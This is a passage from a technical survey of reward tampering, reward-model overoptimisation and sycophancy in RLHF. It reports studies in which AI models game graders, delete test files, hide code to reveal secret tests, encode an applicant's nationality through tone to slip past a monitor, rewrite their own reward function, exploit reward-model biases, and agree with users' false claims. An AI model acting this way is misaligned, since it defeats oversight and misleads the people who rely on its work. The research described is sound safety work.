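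A first round of RLHF also resembles the counterfactual agent in that the policy trains on a reward function it had no chance to influence, because the raters judged answers from earlier models. But the designer chooses Everitt and colleagues' harmless policy because it barely affects the user. Developers choose a starting model for RLHF because it writes good answers, and it may already flatter the raters.

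The likeness to both agents ends when the developer collects new ratings. Everitt and colleagues modelled agents that learn while they act in the world where their reward is computed, and left the details of training on previously collected data to later work. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) note that such offline training can remove most opportunities to tamper, but they expect real systems to alternate between collecting data, learning and acting, which brings the opportunities back. Developers alternate in this way when they retrain a reward model on judgments of the policy's own answers.

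### Feedback on a different action

Freezing the reward model prevents the agent from influencing raters, but it also gives up their new judgments. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) looked for a way to keep live feedback without rewarding an agent for influencing it. They started from Christiano's approval-directed agents.

In decoupled approval, the policy draws two actions at each step, independently from the same distribution. The agent carries out the first, and the supervisor judges the second, called the query. Training then makes the query more or less likely according to that judgment. If the first action tampers with the feedback, it changes the feedback on the query, which was drawn separately. The researchers compare this to having the agent describe each action to a supervisor and wait for a score before acting,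 so that an action is scored before it can tamper. Decoupling has a similar effect but doesn't require the agent to wait.

Suppose honest work earns an approval of 1. Tampering earns 0, but it adds 5 to whatever feedback the supervisor gives at that step.

| Action carried out | Feedback if the query is honest work | Feedback if the query is tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 1 | 0 |
| Tampering | 6 | 5 |

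In ordinary training, the agent gets feedback on the action it carries out, so honest work scores 1, tampering scores 5, and tampering looks better by 4. Decoupled training produces all four combinations of the action carried out and the action rated, and honest work scores 1 point higher than tampering whichever action is carried out. If the agent tampers half the time, the average feedback is 3.5 for honest work and 2.5 for tampering.

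The same thing happens with any offset c that depends on the action carried out and not on the query. Policy-gradient training, a common form of reinforcement learning, multiplies the feedback by ∇ log π(k | s), the direction in which to adjust the policy π to make query k more likely in situation s. Writing δ(s, k) for the supervisor's true approval, the average update is

E[ (δ(s, k) + c) ∇ log π(k | s) ] = E[ δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s) ] + E[c] · E[ ∇ log π(k | s) ]

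The last term splits into a product of averages because the agent drew the two actions independently. The second average is zero, since averaging ∇ log π over the policy's own choices gives the sum of ∇π over all possible queries, and the probabilities always add up to 1. The offset therefore disappears, and the average update is the same as it would be with honest feedback. In ordinary training, c is large exactly when the agent has just tampered, so the term no longer splits this way and the offset stays.

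With two possible actions, the average push on the log-odds of tampering is p(1 − p) times tampering's lead in feedback, where p is the chance that the agent tampers. At p = 0.5, the average push is 0.25 × 4 = 1 towards tampering in ordinary training and 0.25 away from it in decoupled training. Individual updates can still reinforce tampering, which happens when the agent tampers and the queried action is also tampering. A large offset also makes the training noisier.

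Kumar and colleagues had built REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world, to study such problems. An agent is supposed to collect apples, and its feedback is a number encoded by the distance between two physical blocks. The agent can push or carry these blocks, much as a real system might influence a person who rates it. Moving one block distorts the feedback for a single step, while moving the other distorts all later feedback.

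Uesato and colleagues used a task in which small apples were worth 1 point each and a large apple behind a locked door was worth 10. They counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent received ever differed from the true value by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
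| Approval of the action carried out | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward through a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with a secure channel had nothing to gain by moving the blocks, so 6 per cent is probably about how often an agent disturbs them by accident. Most of the improvement came before decoupling, when the researchers trained each action on its own approval score alone. They could do this because the score already took the action's long-term effects into account. An agent trained this way gained nothing by walking over to the blocks for a later reward, and tampered only when its route to the apples took it past them. Decoupling then removed most of the remaining tampering. With Q-learning, another training method, the rate fell from 26 to 12 per cent.

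The tampering detector caught every tampering episode by an earlier agent. A new agent, trained against the detector, learned to go back and forth between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered without setting off the detector in 46 per cent of episodes.

The setup of these experiments favoured decoupling because the supervisor was a neural network that had learned from the true rewards, so its approval was close to accurate. Training also took about 100 million steps, far more than people could judge.

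The proof also fails if tampering affects feedback on some queries more than others. Suppose tampering adds 5 only to feedback about tampering itself. If the agent tampers with probability p, the average feedback for tampering is 5p, which exceeds the 1 for honest work once the agent tampers more than 20 per cent of the time. Below that level, training still reduces tampering. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing. They suspect that decoupling may still work if these actions are rare enough, but have not proved it.

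Both kinds of influence can occur with human raters. If a month of pleasant answers makes a rater more generous about everything, the effect cancels, but not if it makes the rater fonder of pleasant answers in particular. Decoupling also does not protect against an answer that misleads the rater judging it, because the rater has to read the query.

### Tasks with several steps

In longer tasks, a policy can influence its reward even when the evaluator never changes, because an early step can alter what the evaluator sees later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a remedy called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each action credit for the rewards that follow it, while MONA gives credit only for the immediate reward and an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes that estimate without seeing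 what the action leads to, so a plan earns approval only if the overseer can tell in advance why it is good. The researchers used causal influence diagrams to prove that this objective gives an agent no incentive to control later states or rewards.

In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to solve it. The model was rewarded for writing correct tests, even if they didn't cover the whole problem, and for writing code that passed them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, followed by poor code that passed them. Under MONA, with the same rewards at each step, it scored lower on its own tests but wrote better code, as measured by held-out tests.

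In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to decide whether to approve the loan. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to pass nationality on through its tone, which the monitor did not catch. It summarised a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and expressed doubts about identical finances when the applicant was English. The MONA-trained model's decisions did not depend on nationality, and were about as accurate as they could be without it.

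A variant of the loan experiment shows that freezing an evaluator is not enough. The researchers gave the rewritten application to a frozen copy of the model and based the approval on its decision, instead of asking an overseer to judge the application. The policy again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the frozen copy responded to it. The earlier protection had come from the overseer judging the rewrite without looking at its results.

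The third test was a grid world in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects this, but an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) re-examined the released results. Under ordinary training, a neural network policy blocked the camera to score twice 91.5 per cent of the time. Under MONA, it never did so and behaved as intended 99.9 per cent of the time.

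Those figures come from an overseer with exact knowledge of the task. Heath replaced it with networks trained on examples to predict whether an action would lead to intended behaviour or to hacking, which is closer to using a reward model. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. The agent had barely learned to push a box and was unlikely to have learned to block the camera, so this result is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

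MONA adds little to ordinary chat training, where each trial already consists of a single answer. Farquhar and colleagues say this is why it cannot solve sycophancy, and that an agent can still gain by making a human rater believe an action will turn out well. Under MONA, an agent also gets no credit for good plans the overseer cannot understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts at first and later proved brilliant. They do not recommend the method for current systems, whose reward hacking they think developers can still detect and correct.

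### Errors that a planner could seek out

None of these methods prevents a policy from gaming the reward model. Freezing makes gaming easier in one respect, because the reward model's mistakes stay the same for the whole run. The measured effect of optimising against those mistakes can be large. A policy ordinarily finds them by trial and error, though one that could plan might find them by reasoning.

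The reward model will be wrong about some situations unlike any in its training data, even if the raters are always right, developers keep updating the model, and the policy pursues only predicted approval. When researchers searched for the image that a neural network rated most dog-like, they got a strange pattern that looked nothing like a photograph of a dog. An agent that understands the world well might work out which situations would get such extreme scores, and how to bring one about, without ever having tried it.

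New ratings would normally correct the reward model's mistake once the agent had exploited it. But a single attempt could do serious harm before anyone rated it, and the agent might foresee the correction. The correction would lead to behavior that the current reward model scores lower, so the agent would have a reason to prevent it. The agent in Everitt and colleagues' grid world does this by avoiding the user.

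One response is to penalise situations unlike the training data. Recognising that a situation is unfamiliar should be easier than judging whether it is good, but the penalty also applies to harmless new situations and might encourage an agent to keep the world from changing. Developers could also train several reward models and use their average score, which fails if the models share a mistake. Using the lowest score makes the agent overcautious. A penalty like the KL term in RLHF limits the damage but makes the agent less useful. Developers could also penalise the agent for searching for exploits, if they could recognise when it was doing so.

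It is uncertain whether any of this would be enough, or even necessary. Larger reward models may simply make fewer serious mistakes. If they don't, developers might have to abandon separate reward models and train directly on expensive human judgments.

The argument also assumes that training produces a policy that pursues predicted approval. A policy might instead pick up habits that happen to score well, with no notion of a score. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved during reinforcement learning. They trained copies of each version on invented documents about what its automated grader rewarded. One set said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other set said the reverse. A model that aims only to complete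 the task or follow its developers' wishes should not favor whatever the grader rewards when that conflicts with what leadership prefers.

The researchers then gave the models a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. An early version broke the promise 40 per cent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 24 per cent when they described one that rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent. Further reinforcement learning had made the model's behaviour depend much more on how the documents described its grader.

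These versions had no safety training, and most of the tests involved coding, where an automated grader checks the work. Training on a model of human approval may have a weaker effect. Even so, the experiment shows a gap in the causal argument. The diagrams describe what the training objective rewards, but a trained policy may learn a more general tendency to seek high scores and act on it in settings where tampering is possible.

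### When the reward code is within reach

Freezing a reward model means the developer stops updating it, but others may still be able to change it. A policy that only writes chat answers has no access to the reward model's files, but one that runs commands on a computer may, and the boundary between the policy and those files can be weaker than it looks. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of a Super Mario game that let players run arbitrary code through particular sequences of moves. A capable agent could in principle use such a bug to set its own score.

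In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues tested what language models do when they can edit their own reward function. They first trained the models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. The models then rewrote their reward function in fewer than 1 per cent of trials, without being trained to, according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026). Neither retraining the models not to game the earlier tasks nor training them to be harmless eliminated the behaviour.

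Uuk and colleagues call this weak evidence about real systems, because developers may never train a model on such a series of tasks. But a low rate is less reassuring during training than in ordinary use. If a policy tampers once in a thousand trials, a million trials contain about a thousand cases, and reinforcement learning makes behavior that earned high reward more likely.

In later tests, some coding agents interfered with the files that graded their work. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, only one of three commercial agents, Gemini 2.5 Pro, deleted or changed the test file. The benchmark showed no significant trend in reward hacking over time. Højmark and colleagues found that both early and late versions of o3 searched for or opened the grader's files, in up to a third of attempts on some tests. They also describe an evaluation by METR, a research organisation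 that tests AI systems, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. An agent that reads a grader can game it much more easily, even if it leaves the grader unchanged.

Developers can keep the reward process on a separate machine that the policy cannot reach. Kumar and colleagues treat protecting the reward process as a computer security problem, and think many current systems solve it by keeping the agent's actions well apart from its feedback. Everitt and colleagues expect that a sufficiently capable agent could get around most such defences, so they look for training objectives that give it no reason to try.

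## What happens when a policy is optimised against predicted approval

A little training against a frozen reward model usually improves a policy's answers, even though the reward model makes mistakes. Too much training leads to overoptimization, which can leave the answers worse than they were before this training.

### How a rare mistake takes over

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example with three possible answers to a prompt. In a slightly simplified version, one answer is good, one is mediocre, and one is poor but has a worthless feature, such as an impressive list of invented sources, that raises its score. The reward is 0.6 times the true quality plus 0.4 times the feature.

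| Answer | Starting probability | True quality | Worthless feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Mediocre | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Poor | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.64 |

An ordinary accuracy test would reveal little wrong with this reward model. When the starting policy writes two different answers, the model scores the better one higher 92 per cent of the time, because the policy rarely writes the poor answer.

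As in the leap-year example, the policy that best trades reward against the KL penalty multiplies each starting probability by exp(reward/λ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. λ is the weight on the penalty, written as β in earlier formulas. A smaller λ means stronger optimisation.

| | Good | Mediocre | Poor | Mean reward | Mean quality | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0 |
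| λ = 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| λ = 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 3.05 |

At λ = 0.1, optimisation mainly shifts probability from the mediocre answer to the good one, so quality improves. The poor answer scores 0.10 more than the good one, which multiplies its odds against the good one by exp(0.10/0.1), or 2.7. It started out 24.5 times rarer, so it is still about nine times rarer. At λ = 0.02, the same lead multiplies the odds by exp(5), or 148, and the poor answer becomes the most common. The mean reward rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that would see steady progress even as quality fell.

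Best-of-n has the same problem. Mean quality is 0.84 with four draws and 0.47 with a hundred.

### What live raters thought

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports a test for this effect with human raters. The team trained a range of policies to summarise Reddit posts, using an early version of their reward model and a different KL penalty for each policy. Raters then compared the policies' summaries with those the posts' authors had written.

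Raters preferred the lightly optimised policies to the starting model. With more optimisation, their preference for the policies' summaries fell further below what the reward model predicted. Eventually predicted and actual preference became anti-correlated, so people tended to like higher-scoring summaries less.

This is direct evidence that raters and the reward model diverge, because people judged the same text that the reward model had scored. It also shows that developers can avoid the problem if they check with raters and stop optimising in time. Raters preferred summaries from the team's finished model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, to human-written ones 61 per cent of the time. For a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43 per cent.

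Some of the gains came from longer summaries. Length explained about a third of the advantage that the team's larger model, with 6.7 billion parameters, had over an imitation-trained model of the same size. The reward model favoured length more than people did. When a rater had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the shorter version 76.4 per cent of the time, compared with 62.6 per cent for the larger reward model.

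Overoptimisation also happens with metrics that are not learned. The researchers ran best-of-n with ROUGE, a formula that scores a summary by its overlap with a human-written one. Quality peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level than with any of the reward models.

### The curves that Gao and colleagues fitted

Tracing the rise and fall precisely would take a great many human ratings, which are expensive to collect. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human raters with a large "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. The researchers used it to score pairs of answers and recorded the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one.

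They collected 100,000 such comparisons, set aside a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold model's scores for the answers. Most of the reinforcement-learning runs used no KL penalty, because they had found that a penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold scores.

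They measured distance from the starting policy by d, the square root of the KL divergence, and set the starting policy's average gold score to zero. Two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α and β are constants fitted separately for each method and reward model (this β is not the penalty weight). Broadly, α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors then reduce it. Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak.

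| Method | Distance at the peak | Gold score at the peak | Distance at which the whole gain is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | α/(2β) | α²/(4β) | α/β |
| Reinforcement learning | exp(α/β − 1) | β exp(α/β − 1) | exp(α/β) |

With best-of-n, the gain disappears at twice the distance at which it peaks, or four times the KL divergence. With reinforcement learning, it disappears at about 2.7 times the peak distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence.

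For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak comes at a KL divergence of 4, or about 148 draws. Losing the whole gain would take a KL divergence of 16, or about 24 million draws, and few developers would ever sample that many.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable near the start of optimisation, where it implies an infinitely steep climb that the researchers think is wrong.

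*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for the square root. If the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a policy at KL divergence K can raise average quality by at most σ√(2K). In the proof, the gain cannot exceed K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t, and this limit is lowest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Even with a perfect reward model, doubling the maximum gain therefore requires four times the KL divergence.

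### What changes the curves

Larger proxies withstood optimisation better. In the reinforcement-learning runs, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, while α stayed about the same. Training on more comparisons also helped, though proxies of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000. Training on 8,000 different comparisons improved the proxies, but training four times on the same 2,000 did not.

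Gao and colleagues found that a policy with 6 billion parameters exploited the reward model about as soon as a smaller one did. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. The larger policy gained less from optimisation because its answers were better to begin with. They tested only two sizes, however, and thought neither policy could deliberately manipulate a reward model.

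Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach a given proxy score. A KL divergence of 10 is therefore a poor guide to how hard a policy has been optimised unless the method is also known. When the researchers compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the curves looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

Results for a single question can be erratic. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 gave the usual answer, a sponge, which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 gave an answer about a tornado, with a higher proxy score of 0.90 but a lower gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 gave an answer about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge answer's.

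The gold standard was itself a reward model, so the curves show divergence between two models rather than between a model and a person. They probably understate the problem. The proxies had the same GPT-3 architecture as the gold model and learned from its choices, so they may have picked up some of its mistakes. A policy that exploited a shared mistake would raise both scores. The gold model was also perfectly consistent, which human raters are not.

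Gao and colleagues note that their set-up leaves out another source of overoptimization, the gap between the labels and what people want. In the summarisation study, human approval also rose and then fell as optimisation increased, but the study does not show that it followed these formulas.

### When a KL penalty fails

In the runs where Gao and colleagues used a KL penalty, it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. The penalty raised the proxy score a policy could reach at a given KL divergence, but not the gold score. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

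Stopping optimisation before the peak is still useful. Whether a penalty can do this reliably depends on how common the reward model's largest errors are.

Suppose the score is true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves centred on zero. The expected quality of an answer that scores c is then

c × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in predicted approval is real, so further optimisation never makes the policy's answers worse. Since the gold scores did fall, Gao and colleagues conclude that the proxies' errors were not all of this kind. They attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those the proxies had trained on. For instance, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, a proxy might keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

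The KL penalty depends on how rare a policy's answers are under the starting model and not on how wrong their scores are, which is a weakness when the errors can be very large. If the starting model writes some type of answer with probability p, a policy that writes only that type can have a KL divergence of just log(1/p). This is 3.9 for a type that comes up once in 50 answers and 13.8 for one that comes up once in a million.

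In the three-answer example, the poor answer's score was only 0.40 too high compared with the others. If it scored 10 instead of 0.64, the policy would give that answer more than 99 per cent of the time even at λ = 1, which is ten times the penalty that had improved quality.

If the reward model's errors follow a bell curve, there is little danger of the policy exploiting very large ones, because errors quickly become rarer as they get larger. Favouring outputs with an error of at least t standard deviations requires a KL divergence of roughly t²/2. If the KL penalty has weight λ, the net gain is about t − λt²/2, which is greatest at t = 1/λ and falls for larger errors.

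When errors are heavy-tailed, the chance of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. If that chance is 1/t², reaching such errors takes a KL divergence of only 2 log t, so the net gain, t − 2λ log t, grows without limit whatever the value of λ.

A policy could take advantage of this by changing very little. It could answer as before 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise give an answer with an error above a million, which the starting model would write once in a trillion answers. Average predicted approval would rise by about 2,000 points, while the KL divergence from the starting model would be less than 0.03. True quality would not improve, because the error is unrelated to it. If instead the answers with the largest errors were bad, quality would fall.

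This result concerns the best possible policy, which training may not find. Reinforcement learning reinforces answers that the policy has written, so it is unlikely to find a one-in-a-trillion answer unless more common answers lead towards it. Developers can also cap the reward, which removes the unlimited gain but not the smaller errors below the cap. Gao and colleagues' theory covers only bell-curve errors and small bounded ones, so it doesn't settle whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors.

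### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

If optimising against a reward model is the trouble, it might seem better not to have one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy on raters' comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. It starts from the reweighting rule in the three-answer example, which gives the best policy for a given reward. Turning the rule around gives the reward for which a given policy π would be best:

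r(x, y) = λ log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + a term that depends only on the prompt x

The last term is the same for both answers in a comparison, so subtracting one reward from the other cancels it. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry loss gives a loss that involves only the policy and the starting model. Training then raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

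In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the policy contains its own reward model, fitted to the same limited set of comparisons that a separate reward model would use. If raters tended to choose confident answers, DPO makes confident answers more likely. As a side effect, it also changes the probabilities of answers that no rater saw, for which the comparisons provide no direct evidence.

DPO can also move a policy a long way. With λ at 0.1, fitting a 95 per cent preference for one answer requires a reward gap of 3, so the two answers' relative probability must change by a factor of about ten trillion (30 in its logarithm). If only one rater judged each pair, the loss for that pair keeps falling as the gap widens, even past the point where the fitted preference reaches 95 per cent.

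*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO and similar methods. These methods gave no proxy score to track, so the researchers measured how often GPT-4 preferred the trained policy's answers. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fit this win rate well as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence itself. A quadratic curve in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fit about as well, so the results don't single out one formula.

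The researchers also tried correcting for answer length, which smaller models exploited more than larger ones did. The correction changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, but it did not reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse. The judge, like Gao and colleagues' gold model, was a language model, so these results do not measure what people would have preferred.

### Ensembles, caution and more data

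One remedy is to average the scores of several reward models, known collectively as an ensemble. Developers can also subtract a penalty when the models disagree. Suppose four reward models score the three answers from the earlier example, and some of them mistakenly reward the worthless feature. The mistaken models give the poor answer 0.64, and the others give it 0.24. All four give the good answer 0.54.

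| Models that make the mistake | Average score of the poor answer | Average minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| 4 of 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Averaging the scores of four reward models is enough to rank a good answer above a poor one when one model is wrong. When three are wrong, the two answers tie on average, but a penalty for disagreement between the models lowers the poor answer's score well below the good one's. Neither method helps when all four are wrong, because the models agree.

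Reward models in an ensemble are likely to share mistakes if they learned from the same raters or began as the same language model. This fits two findings that Aouad and colleagues cite. Coste and colleagues found that ensembles help mitigate overoptimization, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that they mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

Methods that allow for errors in a reward model can also be too cautious. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) compares two such methods. Both consider every set of true rewards within some distance of the model's scores. The standard method picks the policy with the best worst-case reward. The paper's alternative minimises worst-case regret, meaning how far a policy could fall short of the best one for the same true rewards. In practice, it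 adds a bonus for high-scoring answers that the policy rarely gives, so the policy spreads its probability among the promising answers.

| Training method | Peak gold reward |
|---|---|
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 |
| GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm | 1.27 |
| PPO, the algorithm used for InstructGPT | 1.20 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 |

The standard cautious method reached a lower peak than ordinary training with no special protection. The peak shows how good a policy can get if the developer knows when to stop training, but a developer who sees only the proxy score would not know when that is.

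The simplest remedy is to collect more comparisons before training starts. Aouad and colleagues measured how much this helps in a larger version of Gao and colleagues' experiment. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied up to 300,000 comparisons, and the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The best gold score that a policy could reach grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons.

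Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40 per cent. Growth is this slow because comparisons carry information only about the answers in them, and picking the best of a larger group brings diminishing returns, much as the tallest of 1,000 people is not much taller than the tallest of 100.

The pattern also held when the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the comparison labels. With this noise and the smallest proxy, though, a curve based on log M fitted very slightly better than one based on its square root. Their theory also gives developers a rule for how far to optimise, which is to let the KL divergence grow in proportion to log M. Going further risks overoptimisation, and stopping sooner wastes some of the data. No one has yet tested the rule with human raters.

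Developers can also look for a reward model's mistakes before training a policy on it. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) used a language model to repeatedly propose and refine possible biases. The method recovered known biases and found new ones. Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often wrongly favoured answers with redundant spacing or invented content. Developers can correct the mistakes they find, but this kind of search can't show that none are left.

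### Learning to serve the predictor

If a policy exploits only the reward model's mistakes that earned it reward in training, developers can hope to fix them one by one. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) showed that a model can also learn a general tendency to do whatever it has been told reward models favour.

The researchers further trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, on generated documents such as paper abstracts, company memos and chat logs. These described 52 made-up biases in reward models. According to the documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, even when it doesn't belong, and lower scores to answers that recommend seeing a doctor.

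The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases. They first had it imitate answers that exploited them, and then used reinforcement learning with a simulated reward model that had the same 47 biases. Exploiting the other five brought no reward. One of those five was a supposed preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself.

Reading the documents had little effect on the model's behaviour, but after training on 47 biases, it also exploited the other five much more often. When asked for a one-line poem, it added a verse about the pleasure of writing the poem and expressed hope that the reader had enjoyed it.

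To check whether the model had merely learned to copy any odd habit described in those documents, the researchers gave it several news articles, one of which reported a newly discovered bias, such as a preference for blocks of code. They then asked it about a different article. The model adopted the new habit more often when the news report attributed the bias to reward models than when it named others, such as mathematicians or academic reviewers. A model with the same training except for the documents showed much less of this behaviour.

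Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) obtained a similar result with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They used DPO instead of reinforcement learning, and the model again exploited biases that its training had not rewarded. Training the model only to imitate high-scoring answers generalised less well. They also found an internal feature that was active when the model exploited various biases and when it processed the documents describing them. This suggests a common mechanism, although the feature was also active on unrelated technical text.

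The documents presented the biases as errors, so the model had been told that people would not want chocolate in every recipe, but it still added chocolate. This is a purer case of optimising for the reward model than ordinary gaming is, because the model acted on what it had learned about reward models even where it had not been rewarded for doing so. It did not need to flatter or deceive a rater, so preventing it from influencing raters would not have stopped this behaviour. Correcting the 47 biases it had been rewarded for exploiting would not have stopped it either, since the model had already begun exploiting others.

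The researchers intended to produce this behaviour and made it easy to learn. The documents listed the biases explicitly, and the training rewarded dozens of unrelated ones. The most obvious thing they had in common was that reward models supposedly favoured them. A policy in ordinary RLHF would have to infer its reward model's biases from its scores or learn about them from published research, which now describes real ones. The experiment does not show how often policies do either, or whether a policy that knew of a few real biases would look for more.

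## How a preference for agreement becomes sycophancy

The model that added chocolate to every recipe was following errors in its reward model, since raters would not have wanted that. Sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment, can arise without such errors. If raters like answers that tell users they are right, a reward model that predicts those raters perfectly will score such answers highly. A policy trained on those scores will then learn to agree with users, without any tampering.

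### Agreement in ratings and reward models

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provided the first systematic evidence that ratings and reward models favour sycophantic answers. The researchers first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained with human feedback. The assistants gave an argument more praise when the user claimed to like it, and less when the user claimed to dislike it. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. When a user attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error even though they knew who had written it.

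To test whether human feedback could be responsible for sycophancy, the researchers examined 15,000 comparisons in which Anthropic's raters had chosen the more helpful answer. GPT-4 described how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature changed the chance that a rater would pick an answer, with the others held fixed. The regression predicted 71.3 per cent of new choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features, although no feature changed the chance by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made raters more likely to pick an answer.

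In another experiment, researchers wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 common misconceptions and asks for a comment. Claude 2's reward model, trained on human ratings of helpfulness, scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. Part of this may be a preference for fuller answers, because the correction usually scored higher than the agreeing answer when it also explained why the user was wrong. Even with that explanation, the agreeing answer scored higher 45 per cent of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

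Similarly, human raters tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These raters had not written the prompts and had no stake in the mistaken beliefs, but they could not look anything up. The test was also severe, because the researchers had drawn 4,096 answers agreeing with the misconception in each prompt and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

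Optimising against Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects. Best-of-n sampling with up to 32 draws made answers less likely to adopt a user's wrong guess or repeat a user's mistake. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model more often gave biased feedback on users' work and repeated their mistakes. The policy was already sycophantic when that stage began, so the reward model cannot have been the only cause. But Sharma and colleagues point out that a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have removed it.

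The reward model could often distinguish truthful answers from sycophantic ones, but its ordinary scores did not give truth enough weight. Adding a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation made the same model select less sycophantic answers.

### How optimisation amplifies a slight preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes a policy more likely to agree with a false claim. They start from the same reweighting rule as the earlier examples, but write β for the strength of optimisation, the inverse of the KL penalty's weight, so each answer's multiplier is exp(βr). Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the false claim and 0 if it corrects it. Training then changes the share of agreeing answers by

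Cov( A, exp(βr) ) / E[ exp(βr) ]

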